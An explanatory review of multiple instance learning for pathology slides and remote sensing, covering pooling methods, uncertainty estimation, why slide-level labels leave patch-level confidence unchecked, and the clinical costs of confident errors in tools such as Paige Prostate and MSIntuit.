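# Uncertainty in multiple instance learning for medical imaging and remote sensing: why it matters and how it is tested

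## Bags, instances and uncertainty estimates

Multiple instance learning (MIL) is a branch of machine learning in which only groups of items, called bags, have labels, and the individual items are called instances. An early application was drug discovery, which *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) uses as an example. A molecule can take many shapes, and chemists can observe whether the molecule has an effect but not which shape produces it. In medical imaging, the bag is usually a scan or a tissue slide and the instances are small pieces of it. In remote sensing, the bag can be a mapped region and the instances its pixels.

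A trained MIL model outputs a prediction for the bag, and most models also give each instance a score. A pathologist may use these scores to look first at the highest-scoring parts of a slide. But training compares only the bag prediction with a known answer, so researchers have to test separately whether the instance scores are reliable and whether the model's confidence drops when it is wrong.

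A pathologist examines a lymph node slide from a patient with breast cancer to see whether the node contains a metastasis, meaning that the cancer has spread there. A scanner turns the slide into a whole-slide image of around 10 gigapixels. This is too large for a neural network to process in one piece, so software shrinks the image to a quarter of its resolution along each side and cuts it into patches of 256 by 256 pixels. This gives about 9,500 patches, rounded here to 10,000, each roughly a quarter of a millimetre across. The only label, "contains metastasis" or "does not", applies to the slide as a whole.

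The case is realistic. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes CAMELYON, a public collection of such slides from five Dutch medical centres. All 1,399 slides have a slide-level label, though the public release withheld the labels of the test slides. In 209 slides, the metastases are also outlined by hand. The smallest category, isolated tumour cells, covers clusters up to 0.2 mm wide, which could fit inside one patch out of the 10,000.

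### Why the labels stop at the slide

Hospitals produce slide labels as a by-product of care. Whole-slide images usually come with a written pathology report, as *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* points out, and Litjens and colleagues took their initial labels from such reports. Treatment rarely depends on outlines, so they tend to exist only where a research project funded them. Cheplygina, de Bruijne and Pluim (2018) describe this pattern across medical imaging in *Not-so-supervised*. A radiologist may record that a CT scan shows emphysema without marking where.

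Xu, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow*, estimated the labelling time for 932 slides of pancreatic tumours, which gave 5.1 million overlapping tiles. Labelling every tile, at five seconds each, would take about 7,136 hours. Roughly marking the tumour region, at 80 seconds a slide, came to about 21 hours. Careful outlining falls somewhere in between. The pathologists in *Deep Learning Approach to Classify Cutaneous Melanoma in a Whole Slide Image* needed about 15 minutes per slide even for coarse polygons.

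Some labels describe the whole patient and cannot be assigned to individual patches, however much money is spent on annotation. *A method for spatial interpretation of weakly supervised deep learning models* (Sharma, Liu and Rantalainen, 2025) lists patient outcome, time to event and response to treatment as examples.

### The standard assumption and where it fails

Suppose each patch k has a hidden label y_k, equal to 1 if the patch contains tumour and 0 if it does not. The standard assumption of MIL links these hidden labels to the slide label Y:

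Y = max(y_k)

The slide is positive if at least one patch is positive, and negative otherwise. Raff and Holt (2023) stress in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* that a negative label gives much more information about the patches than a positive one. A negative label means that all 10,000 patches are free of tumour, while a positive label rules out only one of the 2^10,000 possible ways to label the patches, the one in which they are all tumour-free.

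False alarms also affect negative and positive bags differently. Carbonneau and colleagues consider a classifier that mislabels 1% of the instances in every negative bag. It is 99% accurate on those instances but gets every one of those bags wrong, because a single false alarm turns a bag positive and a healthy slide of 10,000 patches would have a hundred. On a slide that contains a metastasis, the same hundred false alarms would leave the slide label correct. It is therefore not very surprising that the best bag classifier is often not the best instance classifier, as Cheplygina and colleagues report.

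Many diagnoses do not fit Y = max(y_k). The full CAMELYON labels, for example, record the largest metastasis on the slide as isolated tumour cells, a micro-metastasis (over 0.2 mm or 200 cells, up to 2 mm) or a macro-metastasis (over 2 mm). The maximum of yes-or-no patch labels cannot distinguish these categories. To do so, a model must account for how many patches are positive and whether they touch.

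Subtyping breaks the assumption differently. If every slide shows kidney cancer and the task is to name the type, there is no negative label. A definite diagnosis of one rare pancreatic cancer in the cohort of Xu and colleagues requires two kinds of tissue, and many regions of the tumour show only one or neither. Carbonneau and colleagues give everyday examples, such as a beach photograph, which needs both sand and water, and a traffic jam, which needs more than one car. They use "collective assumption" for all cases in which more than one instance defines the label. Labels that record a proportion, such as the share of a slide occupied by tumour, also fall into this category.

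Raff and Holt write the whole family of assumptions in one form, in which a bag's label is a function of how many times each relevant kind of instance occurs in the bag. The standard assumption is the special case with one relevant kind, where a bag is positive if it contains at least one instance of that kind.

### From 10,000 patches to one prediction

A MIL model has to accept any number of patches, and its output must not depend on their order. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) describes the general recipe, in which a function f transforms each patch, a pooling step combines the results, and a function g turns the combination into a probability that the slide is positive. In current pipelines most of f is a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on tissue images that turns each patch into a list of numbers. *When Foundation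 Models Disagree* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses five such models. One of them, UNI, outputs 1,024 numbers per patch, so the lymph-node slide becomes a table with 10,000 rows and 1,024 columns.

In the instance-level approach, f is a classifier that gives every patch a score between 0 and 1, and pooling combines the scores. Without patch labels, however, this classifier may learn poorly, and its errors may carry over to the slide prediction. In the embedding-level approach, pooling merges the 10,000 lists of numbers into one list, which g then classifies. This approach tends to do better on slides, but it produces no patch scores.

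The two oldest pooling rules are the mean and the maximum. Suppose an instance-level model gives the one tumour patch on a slide a score of 0.99 and each of the other 9,999 patches 0.01. Maximum pooling outputs 0.99, while mean pooling outputs 0.0101, barely above the 0.0100 it would give a slide with no tumour. But with maximum pooling, one bad patch can determine the slide's score, and only the top-scoring patch contributes to the training update.

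Ilse and colleagues proposed a weighted average in which the network learns the weights. With h_k for the list of numbers that describes patch k, the slide's representation z is:

z = Σ_k a_k h_k, where a_k = exp(wᵀ tanh(V h_k)) / Σ_j exp(wᵀ tanh(V h_j))

The matrix V and the vector w are learned. V and the tanh function convert the patch's numbers into a list of values between −1 and 1, w reduces that list to a single number, and the exponential makes that number positive. Dividing by the total over all patches makes the weights sum to one. The weight a_k is the attention score.

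That last division affects how to read the weights on a heatmap. With 10,000 patches, the average weight is 0.0001. A patch with a weight of 0.02 therefore has 200 times the average weight, but this does not mean it has a 2% chance of being tumour. The weights on a healthy slide also sum to one, so unless they are all equal, some patch will have an above-average weight. Ilse and colleagues call attention a "proxy" for patch scores. Liu and Ji (2024) are more critical in *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation*. They say the weights serve to build a good representation of the bag, and they see a substantial gap between that and a proper prediction for the instance.

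In a recent skin cancer model, the slide-level score did not indicate how well the attention maps would match the tumour outlines. In *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery*, Villiamsson, Fornstedt and colleagues (2026) labelled each of 995 slides as a whole and outlined tumour only on the 113 tumour slides in the test set. The model separated tumour slides from tumour-free ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.998, which means that a random tumour slide outscored a random tumour-free one 99.8% of the time. But the area shared by the attention maps and the pathologists' outlines was on average only 41% of the area they covered together. Villiamsson and colleagues attribute this partly to the outlines, which sometimes include tissue around the tumour, and small misalignments also lower this measure.

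Attention extends easily to several diagnoses. CLAM, the method in *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020), builds a separate slide representation for each class. It also learns to sort the most and least attended patches for each class into different clusters.

Because an attention model's extra flexibility frees it from the constraint Y = max(y_k), it can learn the reverse rule, "positive unless something harmless is present". Raff and Holt tested for this with synthetic bags that contained a true positive signal and an easier, misleading cue, which they altered at test time so that it predicted the wrong label. A model with an AUROC above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing must have learned the cue. Five prominent designs failed, including attention pooling, while an older network that takes the maximum of instance scores passed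 the basic test. Synthetic bags show what a model can learn, but not how often it happens on real slides. The flexibility is a concern for cancer detectors but an advantage in subtyping, where the standard assumption is false anyway.

### Confidence and two sources of doubt

If the model outputs a probability of 0.97 for "contains metastasis", its confidence in that answer is 0.97. If it outputs 0.03, the answer is "does not contain metastasis" and the confidence is again 0.97. Common measures of uncertainty are one minus the confidence and the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. Patch predictions can have a confidence in the same way.

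Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, when the same image is compatible with more than one answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Most people would put both at fifty-fifty, but they could look up the word in a dictionary. On the lymph-node slide, a few blurred cells that could be tumour or normal tissue create aleatoric uncertainty, while a tumour type missing from the training slides creates epistemic uncertainty.

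The most widely used formula splits the total between the two. It averages over the versions of the model that the training data leave plausible:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + mutual information

The first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty and the second represents epistemic uncertainty. If two equally plausible versions of the model both give a slide a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0 and the other gives 1, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

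Extra measurements can sometimes reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although textbooks often describe it as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible. When the standard stain left a CAMELYON slide unclear, Litjens and colleagues examined a neighbouring section with a second stain, for the protein cytokeratin, which makes tumour cells far easier to see. The doubt was irreducible only for someone restricted to the first stain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap on one measurement and separate once a second is available, and *JUCAL* (2026) also describes extra measurements as a way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

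The other half of the rule also fails. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which all training data come from one region, where labels are coin flips, but the prediction is for a second region, where a hidden bit determines the label. The formula above classifies all the uncertainty in that prediction as epistemic. No amount of data from the first region would reduce it, although one observation from the second would remove it.

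The gap in Young's abstract example can also occur with slide labels. Suppose tumour patches and inflamed patches always occur together, and only on positive slides. No number of additional slide labels could then show which of the two is the tumour, though a single patch label could.

These quantities also have a more basic limitation as warnings of error. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the literature uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities and wrongly ties a model's uncertainty to its accuracy. The entropy of a prediction depends only on the model's probabilities, not on the correct answer, so a model can be certain by all of these measures and still be wrong.

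### Three questions to ask of a confidence score

Researchers can only evaluate an uncertainty score by comparing it with known labels, and they use this comparison to test three properties. The first is calibration, which means that confidence matches accuracy. For example, nine in ten slides that receive a confidence of 0.9 should be classified correctly. The second is error ranking, which means that wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones. A hospital that wants to send its most doubtful slides to a pathologist depends on this more than on exact probabilities. The third is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means that uncertainty rises on input of a kind absent from training, such as tissue from another organ.

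A model can do well at one of these and poorly at the others. If it classifies 900 of 1,000 slides correctly and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every slide, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for ranking errors. If it instead reported 0.60 for each correct slide and 0.55 for each wrong one, the ranking would be perfect but the calibration would be poor. Detecting unfamiliar input is also different from detecting errors, because the model may be right about a slide from a new scanner and may miss a tiny metastasis on a slide that looks like its training data.

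Results from Shen and colleagues show this difference between error ranking and calibration. They trained a separate MIL classifier on the features of each of their five foundation models and derived confidence from how much the classifiers agreed. Their seven tasks ranged from two classes to 30 types of brain tumour. On all three measures of error ranking, the method beat both the best single model and a plain average of the five on every task. It was also the best calibrated on six of the seven tasks, but the plain average was better for kidney cancer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who needs literal probabilities may have to add a separate calibration step.

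Those results concern slides. The same questions can be asked about patches, but assessing calibration and error ranking at that level requires patch labels, which are scarce for the reasons above. Of the 73 studies reviewed in *Computational methods for metastasis detection in lymph nodes*, 26 used CAMELYON16, the 399-slide part of CAMELYON with outlined metastases, so much of this field relies on the same few hundred slides.

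## Why bag labels leave instance confidence unchecked

The usual training loss for a slide classifier is cross-entropy. If p is the predicted probability of tumour, the loss is −ln p for a slide with tumour and −ln(1 − p) for a slide without. The patch scores affect the loss only through p. Suppose a slide has one tumour patch and one inflamed patch, and the model uses maximum pooling. If the tumour patch scores 0.98 and the inflamed patch 0.02, then p is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. Swapping the two scores makes the model confidently wrong about both patches but leaves p and the loss unchanged, so training does not correct the error.

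### What positive and negative slides pin down

A single positive label rules out only one of the 2^K possible patch labelings, and more slides may or may not narrow down the rest. In *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, Sabato and Tishby (2011) prove that the number of bags needed to learn to classify bags grows roughly with the logarithm of the bag size, so having 10,000 patches per slide is no great obstacle to slide classification. But they also point out that no such guarantee exists for classifying instances. In their counterexample, every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, so all bags have the same label. This resembles the earlier example of tumour and inflamed patches that always occur together.

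Negative slides are much more informative because every patch on them is known to be negative. Under maximum pooling, a single high patch score on a negative slide raises the loss. If the inflamed patch resembles tissue that also occurs on healthy slides, training on those slides will lower its score.

Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, turn this into a precise condition. For a patch of kind x, let c(x) be the probability that it came from a positive slide. Tumour patches have c(x) = 1, since they occur only on positive slides. Doran and Ray prove that a learner can find an accurate instance rule if some γ > 0 exists such that

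c(x) ≤ 1 − γ for every kind of negative patch.

The condition requires every kind of harmless tissue to appear sometimes on a negative slide. Ordinary fat easily meets it, but a tissue reaction that occurs only around tumours has c(x) = 1 and does not. For tissue between these extremes, a smaller γ means that fewer slides help distinguish it from tumour.

The result concerns what a suitable algorithm could learn from enough slides, so it offers less assurance than it may seem to about a particular network trained on a few hundred. Attention pooling also weakens the constraint from negative slides, because a patch on a healthy slide can have a very large attention weight without being penalized in training, as long as the slide's final prediction is low.

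In *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning*, Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues (2017) trained the same type of classifier ten times on lung CT scans of people with and without chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), each time using a random 80% of the training scans. Each classifier then labeled 50 regions per scan. All ten correctly called one patient's scan positive but disagreed about which of its regions were diseased. They split on several regions with emphysema, and all ten missed another. Across the five datasets in the study, the most accurate classifier was often not the most stable.

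This check needs no region labels. If two classifiers disagree about a region, one of them must be wrong. But the check can't detect an error that all the classifiers share, such as the region that all ten missed.

### Calibrated slides with miscalibrated patches

Good calibration on slides does not carry over to patches. The noisy-or rule, a common way to combine patch probabilities, treats each patch as an independent chance of tumour:

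p = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_K)

If one model gives the two patches on a slide tumour probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.75 and 0, both models give the slide a probability of 0.75, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 and 1 − 0.25 × 1 both equal 0.75. If the first patch is tumour on 75 of 100 such slides and the second never is, then 75 of the slides are positive and both models are perfectly calibrated on slides. But the first model underestimates the first patch's tumour probability by 0.25 and overestimates the second's by 0.5. Recalibrating its slide probabilities would not help, because they are already right.

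With 10,000 patches, the range of possible patch probabilities is far wider. A slide probability of 0.75 could come from one patch at 0.75 and the rest at zero, or from every patch at 0.00014.

### Small errors under a maximum

Patch errors accumulate under a maximum, even when the patch classifier is far better than the one in the earlier example, with its 1% error rate. Suppose it wrongly flags only 0.01% of healthy patches, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm on a healthy slide with 10,000 patches is

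1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

The same classifier has a false-alarm chance of about 10% on a small biopsy with 1,000 patches. Reducing the large slide's false-alarm chance to 5% would require a patch error rate of about one in 195,000.

Real patches are not independent. Neighbouring patches look alike, so false alarms tend to cluster. Fewer than 63% of healthy slides would therefore have at least one false alarm, though the average would still be one per slide.

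Taking the maximum patch score also favours overestimates. On a healthy slide, the top-scoring patch is the one whose score is most inflated, and a pathologist would look at it first. Training on healthy slides counteracts this by pushing all scores down, but that probably also lowers the scores of faint tumour patches that resemble healthy tissue.

### Easy positives are enough

A macro-metastasis can cover hundreds of patches, some obvious and some subtle. A model can classify the slide correctly from the obvious ones alone. With cross-entropy loss and a standard sigmoid output, the correction from the slide prediction is proportional to p − Y, where p is the predicted probability that the slide is positive and Y is the true label. On a positive slide, this difference is −0.5 when p is 0.5, but only −0.01 once a few obvious patches have raised p to 0.99. From then on, the subtle patches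 receive almost no correction, whatever their scores, and under maximum pooling they receive none.

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* with bags of handwritten digits. Zeros and eights both counted as positive, all other digits as negative, and a tenth of the images in each positive training bag were positive. On test bags with both digits, attention pooling classified the bags almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but its attention scores separated positive from negative images with an AUROC of only 0.58. When Ma and colleagues split the test set, the bag AUROC was 1.00 for bags whose only positives were zeros and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for bags whose only positives were eights. The model had learned to find only the zeros because they were enough to classify the training bags.

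Which digit gets neglected depends on the method. One competing method in the same experiment learned the eights and largely missed the zeros. Ma and colleagues' method, which gives provisional labels to the patches in positive bags and forces a set share of them to be positive, found both. The bags therefore contained the information needed to find both digits, but the ordinary bag loss did not require the models to use it.

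More positives per bag can lower instance AUROC. In a simpler version of the task, with nines as the only positive digit, attention pooling reached a bag AUROC of 1.00 at every share of positives from 5% to 70%. Its instance AUROC rose to 0.95 at 20% and then fell to 0.85 at 70%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the model can ignore most positives when a bag contains so many.

Zhu reports in *How Effective Can Dropout Be in Multiple Instance Learning?* that deleting the most important instances during training typically improves performance. This also suggests that models otherwise don't use all the evidence in a bag.

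The design of the pooling step can affect how well a model classifies instances, even when bag performance barely changes. Jang and Kwon compared several designs on synthetic bags in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* Attention pooling had an AUROC of 0.95 for bags and 0.73 for instances. TransMIL, a transformer in which the instances exchange information before pooling, had 0.96 for bags and 0.54 for instances. "Conjunctive" pooling, which scores each instance on its own features and then takes an attention-weighted average of those scores, had 0.95 for both.

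Jang and Kwon also argue theoretically that, of the five pooling types they consider, only conjunctive pooling can learn instances in general. This cannot be true without further conditions. In Sabato and Tishby's counterexample, all bags have the same label, so the labels contain no information that a pooling rule could use to distinguish the instances. Their experiment is still good evidence that, where the labels do suffice, mixing information between instances can degrade the instance scores while the bag scores stay excellent.

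### Cues that accompany the disease

Doran and Ray use photographs to illustrate another problem. Suppose a program has to learn what a spoon is from image labels alone, and every photograph with a spoon also shows a fork, while no other photograph shows a fork. The program may learn to recognise forks instead and still classify every image correctly. On a slide, the misleading cue could be scar tissue around a tumour, or an artefact of the scanner that a hospital used for its cancer cases. The better such a cue predicts the slide label, the more training reinforces it, so the patches that contain it can get high scores with high confidence.

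A model can also treat the absence of an instance as a cue, as in the tests by Raff and Holt. In the basic test, each instance is a list of 16 numbers. Most instances are background noise, and positive bags also contain one to four instances from a slightly different distribution. Every negative training bag contains one extra, conspicuous instance with values near −10. Because this instance appears in negative bags, it is negative by definition, and a correct model should ignore it. In the test data, Raff and Holt moved it from the negative bags to the positive ones.

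Attention pooling, TransMIL and two other designs went from an AUROC of 1.00 in training to 0.00 in testing, where they ranked every positive bag below every negative one. The fifth failing design, a Hopfield network, had a training AUROC of about 0.5, so it had not learned the task in the first place. mi-Net, the older maximum-based network, and CausalMIL, a newer method that infers a label for every instance, both reached 1.00 in testing.

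If a model classifies a slide as positive because the slide lacks something harmless, no patch on it justifies the prediction, but an attention heatmap will still highlight some patches.

Raff and Holt's other two tests require two different kinds of positive instance in the same bag, and they changed how the models ranked. In the second test, attention pooling scored 1.00 and mi-Net 0.00. In the third, which also changes how often the instances occur, TransMIL scored 1.00 and attention pooling 0.48. CausalMIL was the only deep model that did not fail any of the three tests, but it scored only 0.50 on the second and 0.60 on the third.

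Passing these tests is weak evidence that a model respects the MIL assumption. An old method that copies the bag label to every instance, and so ignores the assumption by design, passed the basic test with an AUROC of 0.998. Raff and Holt therefore recommend using the tests to catch faulty models and warn against using them to certify that a model is sound.

### Patch scores against tumour outlines

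Synthetic bags show that these failures can happen. In *Beyond accuracy*, Keshvarikhojasteh, Aubreville and colleagues (2025) compared patch scores on real tissue with outlined tumour regions in three public datasets. The first was CAMELYON16, and the second was CATCH, which has 350 slides of seven types of skin tumour in dogs. The third, the breast cancer set from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA BRCA), has 1,038 slides of two cancer types, and a pathologist helped outline the tumours on its test slides. They trained each model on slide labels alone, five times with different random seeds. The patch features came from a network pretrained on everyday photographs.

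Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues gave each patch a label of 1 inside an outlined region and 0 outside, and measured agreement with the patch scores in three ways:

- Mutual information measures how much the score reveals about the label, in any form.
- Spearman's rank correlation measures whether tumour patches tend to rank higher. It is 0 for unrelated rankings.
- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises how pure the top of the ranking is. A random ranking scores about the share of patches that are tumour, so values from different datasets are not comparable.

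They call the result "reliability", but it measures localisation. It leaves out tumour-free slides, where there is nothing to locate, so it cannot detect false alarms on healthy tissue. Checking whether confidence drops on the patches that a model gets wrong requires a different test, using expert-labelled patches.

The table gives the slide AUROC followed by the rank correlation, averaged over the five seeds, for the models that matter most here.

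| Pooling, and the patch score used | CAMELYON16 | CATCH | TCGA BRCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention; attention score | 0.85 / 0.29 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.44 |
| Maximum of patch features; selected patches only | 0.80 / 0.00 | 1.00 / −0.05 | 0.93 / −0.06 |
| Maximum of patch probabilities; selected patch only | 0.77 / 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.89 / 0.01 |
| Maximum of patch probabilities; all probabilities | 0.77 / 0.29 | 0.99 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.45 |
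| Mean of patch probabilities; all probabilities | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.98 / 0.45 | 0.98 / 0.30 |

On CATCH, maximum pooling of features classified slides perfectly to two decimals, yet its patch scores had essentially no relation to the tumour. Its AUPRC of 0.65 probably just reflects that about two-thirds of the patches were tumour. On CAMELYON16, the mean of patch probabilities located tumour better than any other model on all three measures, but it was among the worst at classifying slides, barely above chance. A mean gives every patch an equal share of the training signal, but it dilutes a small metastasis, as in the earlier example.

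Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues recommend the instance-mean model as a "strong, trustworthy baseline", but the results do not really support this. Much of the model's lead comes from CAMELYON16, where a hospital could not use the model's slide predictions. On the other two datasets, its rank correlation was lower than that of ordinary attention pooling.

The result for maximum pooling is open to a more serious objection. The score marks only the selected patch and treats all the others as equal, so its rank correlation is almost guaranteed to be near zero, however well the model distinguishes tumour from normal tissue. If a slide has 10,000 patches, half of them tumour, and the model selects a real tumour patch, the correlation is still only 0.01.

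Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues scored the same trained models, which take the maximum of patch probabilities, in two ways: by the selected patch and by all the probabilities. Using all the probabilities raised the rank correlation from 0.05 to 0.29 on CAMELYON16, from 0.00 to 0.47 on CATCH and from 0.01 to 0.45 on TCGA BRCA. Maximum pooling then matched attention pooling on two datasets and came close to it on the third. The CAMELYON16 figure varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

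The objection is therefore mostly right, and the near-zero values should not count as proof that maximum pooling relies on the wrong tissue. It does not resolve the question for the first kind of maximum pooling, which merges features before classifying and has no patch probabilities to check. The remaining evidence for that model is two heatmaps, one from CAMELYON16 and one from CATCH, in which the highest scores fall mainly outside the tumour.

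Some attention models also produce a separate probability for each patch, and the same table of results shows that these probabilities can disagree with the attention scores. For one such model on CAMELYON16, the attention scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the tumour regions, while the patch probabilities had a correlation of −0.03. A claim about how well such a model locates tumour therefore means little unless it specifies which score was used.

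### Better features and better attention

The features in that study were dated, and results are much better with features from pathology foundation models. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) used features from one such model, UNI, on CAMELYON16. Plain attention pooling reached a slide AUROC of 0.987 and a patch AUPRC of 0.932, compared with 0.85 and 0.59 in the study by Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but such a large improvement suggests that the older features caused much of the poor localisation.

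The gap between slide and patch performance did not disappear, however. TransMIL matched the best model in the comparison with a slide AUROC of 0.999, but its patch AUPRC was 0.282. Part of the gap may arise because patch scores are hard to extract from a transformer, which mixes information between patches. Either way, someone who chose a model by its slide score could have picked TransMIL, which had by far the worst patch scores.

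Chraki and colleagues tried to repair attention during training. Their method, CAR-MIL, adds a second, "counterfactual" set of attention weights to the usual "factual" set. Both sets feed the same classifier. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_cls + α L_diff + λ L_div

The first part is the ordinary slide loss on the factual prediction. The second rewards a large difference between the two predictions for the correct class, and the third penalises differences between the two sets of attention scores before they become weights. The numbers α and λ set the balance between the parts. The counterfactual branch has to weaken the prediction while shifting attention as little as possible, which should force the factual weights onto the patches that actually support the prediction.

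The gains on real slides were small. On CAMELYON16, one variant raised the patch AUPRC of attention pooling from 0.932 to 0.948, and the other lowered it to 0.917. Adding the method to TransMIL raised its patch AUPRC from 0.282 to 0.326, which is still very poor.

The gains were larger on synthetic digit bags with labels for both supporting and opposing evidence. In one task, the combined score for the two kinds of evidence rose from 0.53 with plain attention to 0.90. The whole gain came from opposing evidence, since the two methods tied at 0.87 on supporting evidence. To score opposing evidence with plain attention, Chraki and colleagues had simply reversed the attention weights. A simpler alternative, which passes each instance through the ordinary attention model on its own and uses the prediction as its score, reached 0.88 on the combined measure.

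Chraki and colleagues also tested faithfulness, meaning whether the scores reflect what the model relies on. They took correctly classified slides and removed patches in descending order of importance. If the scores are faithful, the model's confidence should fall steadily. Confidence fell steadily with CAR-MIL but did not always fall with plain attention pooling. The comparison slightly favours CAR-MIL because its ranking came from the difference between its two sets of attention scores, a signal that plain attention does not have.

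Removal tests can rank explanation methods differently depending on what replaces the removed regions, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found for breast MRI. When a fixed grey value filled the gaps, the explanation methods did about as well as random masking, probably because the altered images looked unlike anything in the training data. MIL models can drop patches without filling any gap, which avoids the most severe form of this problem, though a tumour slide without its most conspicuous patches may still be unlike any slide in training.

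*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* also warns against confusing faithfulness with clinical plausibility. In the photograph example, a map that highlights the fork is faithful to a model that learned "fork", and removing the fork would sharply lower the model's confidence. A map can therefore score well on a removal test even if the model is confidently wrong on every patch that contains the cue.

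Many papers still offer heatmaps without any such test. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) openly describes its maps as qualitative evidence that pathologists reviewed, not as pixel-level validation. Its maps also rescale the scores on each slide to run from 0 to 1, so the top patch on a tumour-free slide gets the same colour as the top patch in a large metastasis. A pathologist therefore cannot tell from the colours how confident the model is.

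## What confident errors cost in medical imaging

Paige Prostate is a program that helps pathologists find cancer in prostate biopsies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in September 2021. It labels each slide "suspicious" or "not suspicious" for cancer, and on suspicious slides it marks the one spot most likely to be cancer. The FDA's decision summary, reposted in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, describes a test on 728 slides, 311 of them with cancer. The program labelled nine of the cancer slides "not suspicious". It labelled another eight correctly but marked the wrong spot.

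The FDA counted all 17 as misses, which gave a sensitivity of 94.5%. If it had checked only the slide labels, the sensitivity would have been 97.1%.

The pathologist gets no warning when the program gets the label wrong. If only the marked spot is wrong, the pathologist is warned but starts looking in the wrong place. They may still find the tumour, or they may see harmless tissue under the mark and dismiss the warning as a false alarm. The output also has no middle category, so a borderline slide looks the same to the pathologist as an obvious one, and every error appears confident.

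### From the scanner to the treatment decision

An error does the most harm when nobody checks the result. If a laboratory let a model report slides as negative without review, a missed cancer would go undetected until the patient had another biopsy or developed symptoms. The FDA expects a wrong benign diagnosis to delay treatment and, in some cases, to increase illness and deaths. But the harm from unreviewed slides is inferred, because the authorised products do not report results without review. Pathologists have to read the whole slide before they see Paige Prostate's output. Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, likewise describe the authorised systems they found as non-autonomous.

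Laboratories can also use a model to order the worklist, so that pathologists read the most suspicious slides first. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) lists this as a possible use of a prostate cancer model. A pathologist still reads every slide, so a wrong label delays the diagnosis, and the length of the delay depends on the model's confidence. A cancer slide with a score of 0.4 might wait in the middle of the list, while one with a score of 0.01 goes to the bottom, behind every slide the model was unsure about. The delay hardly matters if the laboratory clears its list every day, but it could matter if the backlog is several weeks long. Wrong patch scores do no harm at this step, since only the slide score affects the order.

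Heatmap errors matter much more once the pathologist opens the slide. A heatmap can highlight normal tissue even when the slide label is right, and a pathologist who trusts it may study the wrong area closely and only glance at the tumour. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how radiography readers changed their answers after they saw a heatmap and a yes-or-no AI decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). These figures combine the effects of the map and the decision, so they don't show how much harm a misleading map does when the label is correct.

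CT scans have the same problem, with slices in place of patches. Suppose a model flags a head scan for bleeding if any of its 35 slices looks positive. Small error rates add up across slices, so false alarms on 1% of healthy slices could move up to about 30% of healthy scans ahead of other patients' scans. Now suppose a scan has a small bleed on slice 12, but the model flags the scan because of a harmless calcification on slice 20. The scan rightly goes to the top of the list, and an evaluation of scan labels would count this as a success. But the radiologist opens the scan at slice 20, recognises the calcification and may dismiss the alert. This example is hypothetical, and the harm is inferred from how the workflow operates.

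A biomarker prescreen comes closest to letting a model decide alone. MSIntuit, from the French company Owkin, uses an ordinary tissue slide to predict whether a colorectal tumour has microsatellite instability (MSI), a pattern of DNA errors found in about 15% of these cancers. Guidelines recommend testing every patient because MSI tumours are sensitive to certain immunotherapies and because MSI can be a sign of Lynch syndrome, an inherited cancer risk. MSIntuit's output is either "Undetermined", which means the patient should have the standard laboratory test, or "MSS-AI", which means no further test is needed.

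False alarms do little harm in this design, because they lead only to a test that the patient would have had anyway. But if the tool wrongly rules out MSI in a patient who has it, no later test will catch the error. The patient may miss out on immunotherapy, and relatives may never learn about their own risk.

*Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (Saillard, Dubois and colleagues, 2023) tested MSIntuit on slides from 600 consecutive patients, using two scanners. The tool wrongly ruled out 2 of 83 patients with microsatellite instability (MSI) with one scanner and 4 of 86 with the other. Using it, about 40% of all patients could have skipped the standard test. The study compared the tool with MSI results that were already known, so it documents these errors, but the loss of treatment is an inference.

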